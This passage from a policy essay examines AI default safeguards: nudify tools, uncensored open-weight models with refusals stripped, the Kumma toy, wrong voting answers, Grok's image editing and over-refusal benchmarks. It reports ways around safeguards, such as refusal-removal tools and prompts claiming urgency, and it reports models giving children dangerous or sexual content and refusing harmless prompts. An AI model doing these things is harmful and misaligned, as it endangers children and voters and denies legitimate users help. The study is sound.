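A safeguard in the next model might seem to achieve nothing if anyone can already download Stable Diffusion 1 or Wan. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It is equivalent to setting *s* to 1 for everyone.

They reply that inconvenience stops many people, even if it can't stop determined ones. Their main analogy is online piracy, where one review of the evidence found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, though the copies were still online. They add that many people who make fake nudes are minors with little technical skill. The analogy is imperfect, because a person who gives up on pirating a film can buy it, but there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate. Still, it shows that some people won't look for something that has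 become harder to find.

Image generators provide a better argument against the objection. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports a drastic increase in models of real people on both Civitai and Hugging Face in August 2024, when another developer released Flux, an open-weight model that produced better pictures and was cheap to customise. Stable Diffusion 1 had already been available for two years. If it had given abusers everything they wanted, Flux should have made little difference. An old unprotected model does limit what safeguards in a new one can achieve, but it also falls further behind newer models each year.

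There is also some evidence that people want these images but can't easily make them. In the 4chan data, Medeiros and colleagues found 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, and only 62 received a reply with one. The number of fulfilled requests is probably higher, since people may have posted the image without replying directly to the request or sent it privately, and the software that classified the posts made mistakes. On Civitai, where users could offer payment, customers awarded it for 84% of the requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected from October 2023 to January 2025. Most of those requests didn't involve real people, but they mainly sought add-ons for things the models couldn't already do. When a marketplace allows it, people can evidently pay someone a few dollars to get around this kind of difficulty.

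Some people also learn to generate images. Of the 172 named 4chan users who posted images, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of them had previously been in contact with users who give technical instructions.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, are more pessimistic about friction. MrDeepfakes, a site for sharing such material, closed in 2025, about a week after it became clear that a US law against publishing it would pass. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that sharing and requests then increased on three other forums, and they conclude that the activity moved without shrinking overall. The growth on those forums shows that many people moved, but working out what share did would also require knowing how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes.

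The argument from friction is weakest on one point, which is that casual users don't need to handle a model themselves. One determined developer can download the weights, build an undressing app and sell it to thousands of people who couldn't have built one themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 34 such services with 24 million visitors in September 2023. A safeguard in the weights makes the developer's job harder, but it doesn't hinder customers once the developer has got past it.

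Any obstacles for these customers have to come from the platforms the app depends on, such as app stores, payment companies and the sites where it finds users. Medeiros and colleagues found that two-thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned an undressing app also posted a referral link, which typically earns the person who posts it free credits. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel these rewards. Mentions of it soon dwindled, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits.

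## Language models republished with their safeguards removed

People have removed the refusals from many popular open-weight models and published the uncensored versions, mainly on Hugging Face. Building on one of these versions is now almost as easy as building on the original.

### Why three counts differ

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by security researchers at 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold a model's files). GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30% as irrelevant. No person checked its decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

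From January 2024 to early March 2026, people published 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of them. A compressed copy stores the model's parameters less precisely so that it can run on an ordinary laptop, usually with little loss of quality. The people who remove safeguards and the people who make copies are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those published only one, while three accounts published 52% of the copies.

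Two earlier studies reported different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 models.

| | 10a Labs | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data end in | March 2026 | September 2025 | July 2025 |
| What counts | Models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed | Models whose name, tags or description contain certain keywords | Models without safeguards, whether or not they ever had any |
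| Total | 3,471 originals, plus copies | 8,608, including copies | 11,598, including copies |
| Compressed or packaged for home computers | 8,164 | At least 4,609 | 8,647 |

Much of the difference comes from the copies. Without them, Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 2,950, less than 10a Labs' count of originals.

The totals also depend on which models each study counts. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", so the total may contain models that were trained to play characters but still refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues trace how models derive from one another and from particular training datasets, which lets them find uncensored models that aren't labeled as uncensored. But they also include raw models that never had refusal training. The most downloaded model on their list is the original Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, with almost 20 million downloads. The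 ten most downloaded models, mostly ordinary releases by Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, account for nearly half of all the downloads in the study, and those downloads are very weak evidence of demand for models without safeguards.

Sokhansanj found that the 8,608 repositories had about 43 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38 million of a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads don't measure users, because someone who runs a model on a new rented computer each day may download it every time.

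### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and 10a Labs quotes the older figure.) Sokhansanj chose the 20 models to cover the main model families, not at random, so the average for all 8,608 could be different.

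Some of the 50 prompts, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, are unsafe only by the standards of a particular government. The more worrying result is that compliance with harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the uncensored models in their study, which answered 69% of harmful prompts, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23%. The researchers counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as an answer. The uncensored models answered 89% of the prompts about malware but only 40% of those about adult content. Both studies found that "uncensored" is usually an accurate label, though many of these models still refuse sometimes. Neither study checked whether the instructions would have worked.

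### One-command installation

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. It started to climb quickly around the middle of 2025. A growing supply of models doesn't explain the timing very well, because the supply jumped some months later. People published about 89 new uncensored originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates making them came out and the rate rose to about 338.

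10a Labs attributes the rise mainly to convenience. Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer, and users can install a model from its registry with a single command. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mostly to the family's place in Ollama's registry.

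This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a coincidence in timing. Coding agents also spread during 2025 and made small programs of every kind easier to write. Open-weight models improved too, which gave people more reason to build on them. The highest monthly figures, from late 2025, overlap with the first weeks of the surge in supply. A better test would compare uncensored models in Ollama's registry with similar ones available only on Hugging Face. If applications multiplied only for the first group, convenience would be the likely cause.

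If 10a Labs is right, the finding affects the formula's displacement term, *s*. Uncensored models were already on Hugging Face, so developers who started using them only when installation took one command must be deterred by quite small obstacles. Some of them would presumably give up if installation became harder again, so *s* would be well below 1 for this group, even though they could still download the models.

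### What a registry could change

Developers have to type an uncensored model's name to get it from Ollama, so it isn't strictly the default. Most who do so probably know what they are getting. A developer building a chatbot advertised as never refusing would decline any safeguard the registry offered.

Document-processing programs, such as those that summarise PDFs, seldom need an uncensored model. Some developers may have chosen one because other models refused certain tasks, such as summarising court records of violent crimes, but others may have copied a command from a tutorial without thinking about it. People who install the program get the model its developer chose, and may never learn that it has no safeguards.

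Short of removing the model, a registry could ask the developer to confirm the choice and give a reason, as GitHub does when it blocks a leaked key. It could also install a content filter with the model unless the developer declines. The filter would be easy to delete, so, like other defaults, it would mainly affect careless developers.

There is some evidence that many Ollama users are careless. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports about 10,600 Ollama installations that anyone could reach over the internet, 1,500 of which answered a test prompt from a stranger. Few owners probably wanted that. Censys, which maps devices on the internet, did not look specifically for uncensored models, so this is evidence about Ollama's users in general.

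Removing uncensored models from the registry would be a stronger measure. It would affect at most the 43% of applications that mention Ollama (about 700), and some of their developers would switch to direct downloads. It would also inconvenience security researchers who use the models lawfully. No registry seems to have tried either approach in a way that would let anyone measure the effect.

### Copies outlast takedowns

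Deleting an uncensored model from Hugging Face does not remove copies under other accounts or in other registries. 10a Labs concludes that takedowns aimed at the people who make these models do not meaningfully reduce the supply.

Taking down the original probably wouldn't remove a popular model, because other people have uploaded copies. One prolific account's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies by other people, an average of more than nine each. The rest of the originals average fewer than two, and some may have none. A takedown would work for those with none, at least until someone who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again, but presumably hardly anyone uses these models.

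The second-largest copying account, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere, which is likely, but a count of how many of the 936 can still be downloaded would be better evidence. Lin and colleagues did a similar check. They searched five other hosting sites for the models they had found on Hugging Face and found 33% under the same name. The rest may have been missing from those sites or listed under different names.

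Three accounts make half of the copies, so a host might do better to concentrate on them, though banning them has drawbacks. One has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so banning it would mainly remove models that nobody objects to. The largest account takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. If it closed, people could ask someone else, because compressing a model is largely automatic.

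Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026 the site took down an uncensored version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had named it as a model for offensive cyber operations. Another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without those words in its name, was still there in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Several models by other people that were openly advertised for attacks were also still there. Uploaders can easily get round a rule about a model's purpose by changing the description, because a company testing its own defences and a thief can use the same files.

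Persistent copies also favour safeguards that survive copying, such as filtered training data.

### From repositories to harm

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. There was no label for harmless applications, so even a diary program would count as ambiguous. Again, no human checked the classifications.

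Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review 229 GitHub applications by hand. The reviewers judged most of them benign and only 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for adult ("not safe for work") role-play or storytelling, which many people wouldn't call malicious in itself, though one imitates Hitler and answered nearly every hateful prompt the researchers tried. The share may have grown between the two studies, but the looser definition and the unchecked classifier probably explain much of the gap.

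Many of the applications may also have hardly any users. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total (a star is roughly a bookmark), an average of seven each, and a group of 109 accounts for more than a third of the stars. The best-known malicious example in 10a Labs' study, a hacking assistant, has 201 stars.

Websites can reach more people, because their visitors don't have to install anything. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that run on uncensored models, including 37 for adult role-play and ten for hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had over 14,000 active users. It reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and users found ways around its rules when it tried to remove these scenarios. This is the most serious misuse in any of the three studies. The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from underground forums, but only 32 involved uncensored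 models.

Evidence from particular incidents is thin, and WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes it as anecdotal. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended a tool for removing them.

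The first case is a boast, and it isn't known whether the answer was correct or whether the person could have found it with a search engine. The second is more informative about displacement, because a refusal had evidently hindered a would-be scammer and one reply suggested a way around it. It would be useful to know whether the scammer followed the advice and whether anyone lost money as a result.

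Such cases also don't show how much harm would have happened anyway. WYSU notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their safeguards. If an attacker could have got the same information by rewording a question to one of those, the uncensored model added only convenience, though it might also have encouraged the attacker. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about encouragement than information, having seen uncensored models cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb. Such praise could matter to an isolated person already drifting towards violence, even if the facts in the answer were already available in a library.

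Uncensored models also have lawful uses. Police can use them to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers need a model that will discuss malware. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that a handful of companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, but a much weaker objection to safeguards that are on by default and that people can switch off.

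The number of repositories is also a poor guide to future harm, because the models are improving. A thousand copies of a model that can write working exploits could do more harm than the same number of copies of one that struggles to write a convincing phishing email. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

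Better evidence would have to come mostly from criminal investigations, since a model that runs on someone's own computer sends no logs to its developer. Police who seize a suspect's laptop could record which model was on it, what the suspect asked it, and whether a chatbot with safeguards had refused first. Researchers would learn more about harm from even a few dozen such cases than from another count of repositories.

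## Three incidents: AI toys, voting answers and Grok's image editing

Consumer groups, journalists and researchers have documented a few failures of ordinary AI products in enough detail to show which layer failed and what the companies changed afterwards. The first involved a talking bear that a small company built on someone else's model. The second involved wrong answers about voting, and there is a dispute over whether the testers accidentally bypassed the safeguards. The third involved Grok's image editing, where one company controlled every layer.

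### The Kumma bear

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought the bear and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The other toys were Miko 3, a small robot on wheels; a stuffed rocket from a company called Curio; and a toy that couldn't hold an internet connection.

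Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or a countertop block, and added that it was important to ask an adult. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in increasing detail. The researchers brought up sex first, but the bear then introduced new explicit ideas.

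Kumma gave its most detailed answer about matches, a step-by-step explanation of how to strike one, while running Mistral Large from the French company Mistral. FoloToy lets owners switch to another model on a web page. No OpenAI filter or refusal could have stopped that answer, because the question never reached OpenAI.

Several layers of protection failed in the sexual conversations. Early on, GPT-4o's refusals worked fairly well, and all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex or drugs. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations, and FoloToy's own software doesn't seem to have made up for this. Kumma had no setting for the child's age, whereas the researchers could set the other two toys to age five.

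Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, which was a crude way to stop long conversations from drifting gradually towards sex. This makes the toy a duller companion, and Miko may not have intended it as a safeguard, but only the maker of a product can make this kind of decision.

The differences between the toys suggest that the application layer matters a good deal. At least three of the four seem to rely partly on OpenAI's technology, yet Curio's rocket and Miko 3 refused far more than Kumma did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the makers don't say clearly which models they use, and Miko 3 may also get some guardrails from Google's Gemini. Miko 3's guardrails also had gaps, and with the age set to five, it said that matches might be in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace.

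FoloToy could have prevented the failure most easily, since it knew it was selling a teddy bear and could have tested it for an hour. OpenAI might also have caught it, because the instructions that gave Kumma its personality presumably went to OpenAI with each request, and a classifier could in principle have detected that a cuddly toy was talking about sex. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services and gives companies tools to detect harmful content. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether toy makers have to use those tools, and OpenAI's documentation describes the use of its moderation scores as optional.

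OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's report and told OPB that the toymaker had violated its policies. FoloToy said it would take the bear off the market for a safety audit, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. By December Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports.

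These faults were fixed in about a month. Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy changed the bear after its audit, which suggests that the fix was in the toy maker's own software. But FoloToy had also lost access to OpenAI's models, so the retest can't show how much of the improvement came from new guardrails and how much from a different model.

### Building another bear in 15 minutes

PIRG next tested how easily somebody else could build a toy like Kumma. For the test, which it published in March 2026, it signed up for developer access with five AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI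 teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

The three platforms were Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, so Anthropic's question didn't prevent PIRG from building the bear. A provider that doesn't use the answer to set a filter could still keep a list of the accounts that serve children, and check them all after a case like Kumma. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's work, said an AI company ought to want at least such a list.

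The companies' rules for their own chatbots are much stricter. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. PIRG objects that a child who is barred from ChatGPT can use a toy that runs on the same technology, made by a company that OpenAI has never questioned. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose makers say they use Gemini.

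OpenAI replied that it has strict policies for all developers, takes action against those who break them, and runs classifiers to help ensure that its services aren't used to harm minors. This doesn't contradict PIRG's findings, because PIRG tested what OpenAI checks before granting access, while the classifiers monitor what developers do afterwards. The sign-up test can't show how well the classifiers work, since nobody had bought the bear and there was little for them to detect.

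Kumma is a better test of the classifiers, though it is only one case. The bear was already on sale, and OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG had published its results. Either the classifiers had missed the conversations, or they had flagged them and OpenAI had not cut off the account.

It is also unclear how well a suspension works. In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. The claim may have been false. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may instead have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models or opened an account under another name. Opening another account would probably have been easy, judging by the sign-up test. If FoloToy used an open-weight model, it had the name wrong, because GPT-5.1 isn't open-weight. It may also have bought access through a reseller. Parents can't check which explanation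 is right, and OpenAI could settle only part of the question.

Common Sense Media (2026) tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. All three had guardrails, but it judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. Miko 3 had seemed fairly cautious compared with Kumma in PIRG's test, so how safe a toy seems depends partly on what the testers ask and what they count as unsuitable.

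Outsiders have "practically no idea" how companies test these toys or which guardrails they use, Cross says in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. Regulators could demand that information. In a letter of 12 March 2026 (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), senators supported the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companions and urged the agency to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices. They also criticised the sellers of AI toys for claiming educational benefits without evidence. A case over such claims would put pressure on toy makers, but not necessarily on the companies that supply their models.

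### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report on the results. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led a voter to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day, for example.

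Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

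Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The concern is reasonable because the Claude.ai website has several features that a bare API request lacks. One is the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that Anthropic puts at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that its periodic updates to these instructions do not apply to the API. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two other features, web search and a banner that sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service.

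These features would affect a test of accuracy in different ways. Instructions to be politically neutral don't supply facts such as Michigan's registration deadline. The banner appears alongside the answer, so it might save a voter from a mistake but wouldn't change the score if a tester graded only the text. Web search could correct the answer itself, since a model without it relies on training data that may predate a rule change. When Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 election prompts, the models used web search 92% and 95% of the time.

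If the API requests didn't have web search switched on, IFPG was testing what Claude had learned in training, and some of the errors would probably have disappeared on the website. If web search was on, most of the features missing from the API wouldn't have changed the score.

IFPG replied that it had run a separate internal comparison of Claude's answers through the API and on the website, and found them comparable. This is evidence against Anthropic's explanation, but its strength depends on how many answers were compared. If the error rate through the API is 33% and the testers compare 50 answers from each route, the website's error rate could be 15 points lower and the difference would still be within the margin of error. To reliably detect a drop from 33% to 23%, the testers would need a little over 300 answers from each route.

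Even a large comparison would measure all of the website's features together. If the two routes had the same error rate, the features might do nothing for accuracy, or one might help while another hurts. Separating their effects would require asking the same model the same questions on the same day, with each feature switched on and off. Outsiders can do this only partly, because they can't rebuild the website's full setup through the API. Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt, which it uses in some chats without web search, but not the versions it uses with search. Whether the features help or hurt accuracy therefore remains unproven.

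*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) suggests that the API isn't the whole explanation. The study tested six models in June 2026 on questions about voting in ten states, querying five of the models through an API with web search on. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did so only 64% of the time. Both lacked their consumer safeguards, so much of the gap must come from the models themselves or the way each one searches.

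The 64% doesn't confirm IFPG's error rate of one in three for Claude, though the numbers look similar. De la Fuente and colleagues also marked down correct answers that left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Across all six models, 29% of the English answers fell short, but only 12% were outdated or wrong.

Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed their questions into its consumer chatbot by hand. That chatbot had whatever safeguards Meta gives the public, and it came last, with 61% of its answers accurate and complete. The different procedure makes the comparison with the other five inexact, but safeguards alone clearly don't make a consumer product accurate.

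Companies have made Anthropic's objection before. In 2024, researchers tested election answers from several chatbots and judged 51% of the answers inaccurate. Meta complained that they had used an API instead of its public product, according to VOA. The objection is fair for people who use that product. But if a county library builds a voting assistant on Claude, its visitors get the API's version, without the banner, unless the library adds something similar. If Anthropic is right that its safeguards were missing from the test of Claude, the results are better evidence about products like the library's than about Claude.ai.

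The companies mostly changed their own consumer products. Anthropic updated Claude.ai's default instructions to improve how it handles requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announces in a 20 October update that ChatGPT now includes registration rules, deadlines and voting locations, which the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A developer who builds a voting assistant on OpenAI's API would presumably have to arrange a similar source of information.

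IFPG could use OpenAI's change to measure the effect of a product-level safeguard. It collected answers throughout a study that was still running in early November, so it could compare ChatGPT's error rate before and after the chatbot received the new information. It could then subtract any change over the same weeks in the error rate of a chatbot that had no such update. The result would be rough, because OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time, but it would be better evidence than a comparison between companies.

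NPR itself also tested whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. All five declined at first. NPR got around most refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative persona. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to provoke these answers. That is true, but a real voter might well say they were in a hurry.

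### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture posted there by typing an instruction. Users could also reply to a photo and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly underneath. The person in the photo didn't have to agree. Large numbers of users asked Grok to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and some did the same with photos of children.

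xAI trained the model, ran it and supplied it to a social network that it owned, so no careless downstream developer was involved. xAI could have prevented the harm at any layer by training the model to refuse, filtering the output, or letting people edit only their own pictures.

Several groups estimated how many such images Grok produced. AI Forensics, the nonprofit that later studied Hugging Face's Spaces, examined about 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in early January. The New York Times and the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated totals for longer periods.

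| Estimate | Period | What it counted | Total | Average per hour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 11 days to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men and children | about 3 million of 4.6 million | 11,400 |

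The highest hourly figure is less than twice the lowest, which is fairly good agreement for estimates made with different methods. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 images, enough to estimate the total to within about 30,000. Differences in definition matter much more. CCDH included realistic pictures of anyone in swimwear or underwear, while The New York Times counted only pictures of women and described its figure as conservative.

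CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. The estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

None of these totals is a count of victims, because one woman's photo could lead to dozens of images, some users edited pictures of themselves, and some of the people in the images didn't exist. The totals also leave out whatever people made privately in Grok's separate app.

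xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January 2026 it limited image requests to Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate app without paying. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. It also said it would block such images by location where they were illegal.

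The first restriction reduced the number of people who could use the tool, and the second was meant to change what the tool would do. The New York Times reported that the number of images fell sharply once users had to pay. Some of those users probably moved to the free app, but the restriction could still have prevented harm, because an image that appears under a woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues can see it, does damage that a private copy may not.

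The rise is harder to explain than the fall. The New York Times counted about 310,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the next nine. The editing button was already available before the surge, and on 31 December Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. A permissive setting made the images possible, but publicity seems to have determined how many people used it and when.

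To test the later restrictions, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, and in many cases told it that the person pictured hadn't consented. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. Reuters also had no equivalent test from before the restrictions, so its results show that the safeguards often failed but not how much they had improved. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts.

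The affair also helped to change European law. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, which took effect in July 2026, added a ban on AI "nudification" apps that also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission, the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Its rule against systems that lack reasonable safeguards matters most for a general-purpose tool like Grok, because the tool's maker can say that it was never designed to undress anyone.

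It is unclear how much of the Grok episode the ban would have covered. Many of the 3 million images showed people in bikinis or underwear, and regulators will have to decide which of those count as intimate. They will also have to decide whether a safeguard that fails as often as Grok's did in Reuters' test is reasonable. The ban is a few days old, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced the number of images.

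### Failures without rates

One clear example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail in a particular way, and these cases show three ways. A toy maker can rely on refusals that weaken during a long conversation, a supplier can have a rule about children without asking who its customers are, and a company can release an editing tool that accepts requests its rivals refuse.

Finding out how often these failures happen takes much more evidence. PIRG bought only four toys and didn't choose them at random. Testers also try to provoke bad outputs, as they should. Common Sense Media's 27% is the share of bad outputs in its testers' conversations, and a five-year-old who mostly asks for dinosaur stories might get far fewer. But a child who talks to the bear every day for a year might still get one eventually.

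Anthropic gave a rare figure for how often a risky request comes up. In one week of September 2026, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations. The rate will have risen as the election approached, and this low figure leaves out more common questions, such as when to register. Estimating how many voters Claude misled would require the number of those questions, the error rate on the website, and the share of people who acted on the answer without checking it.

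Grok's images are easier to count than the harms from AI toys or chatbots' voting answers because Grok posted them in public. Children talk to toys in private, and a voter who misses a deadline may never connect it with a chatbot. The Grok incident is the best documented of the three, but it may not be the largest or typical of the harm that permissive defaults cause.

Safeguards that work leave even less evidence. If a default-on filter had stopped another company's bear from discussing sex, PIRG would have had nothing to report, and that company might never have known the filter was there. A collection of incidents includes failures of both strict and permissive defaults but almost none of their successes, so counting incidents can't show which default prevents more harm.

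## What strict defaults cost legitimate users

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about overdoses and gets a refusal won't appear in any collection of incidents. Researchers look for this kind of overblocking by sending models harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting the refusals.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

XSTest, the first of these tests, has 250 safe prompts written by hand. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a typical prompt, which uses "kill" to mean ending a computer process. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts.

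Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, most of them now old. Four of the results on OR-Bench differ widely:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and OR-Bench found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Strict training probably tends to cause needless refusals, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so the tradeoff is avoidable.

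Newer models rarely refuse harmless prompts from the older tests, but an input filter can still block harmless prompts before a model can answer them. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six newer models 5,914 prompts labelled harmless. The models answered nearly all the prompts from the older tests, but Anthropic's input filter for Claude Opus 5 stopped 517 of the 5,914 prompts (8.7%).

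Biologists fare worse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts. Each set applies the same protein-design task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ and something like a bacterial toxin. Of 19 models tested in May 2026, the most permissive refused 0.1% of the prompts and the strictest refused 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the risk levels apart, though six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling them apart, and no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

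*BioFirewall* (2026) similarly compares models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, so Sonnet 5's extra refusals were mainly of harmless sequences.

Separate content filters vary just as much. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them, and some, including Google's ShieldGemma models, blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. Filters also had trouble with harmful prompts disguised by a cipher, so a strict filter can block an honest question in plain English and still miss a dangerous one that has been encoded.

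### When harmful requests are rare

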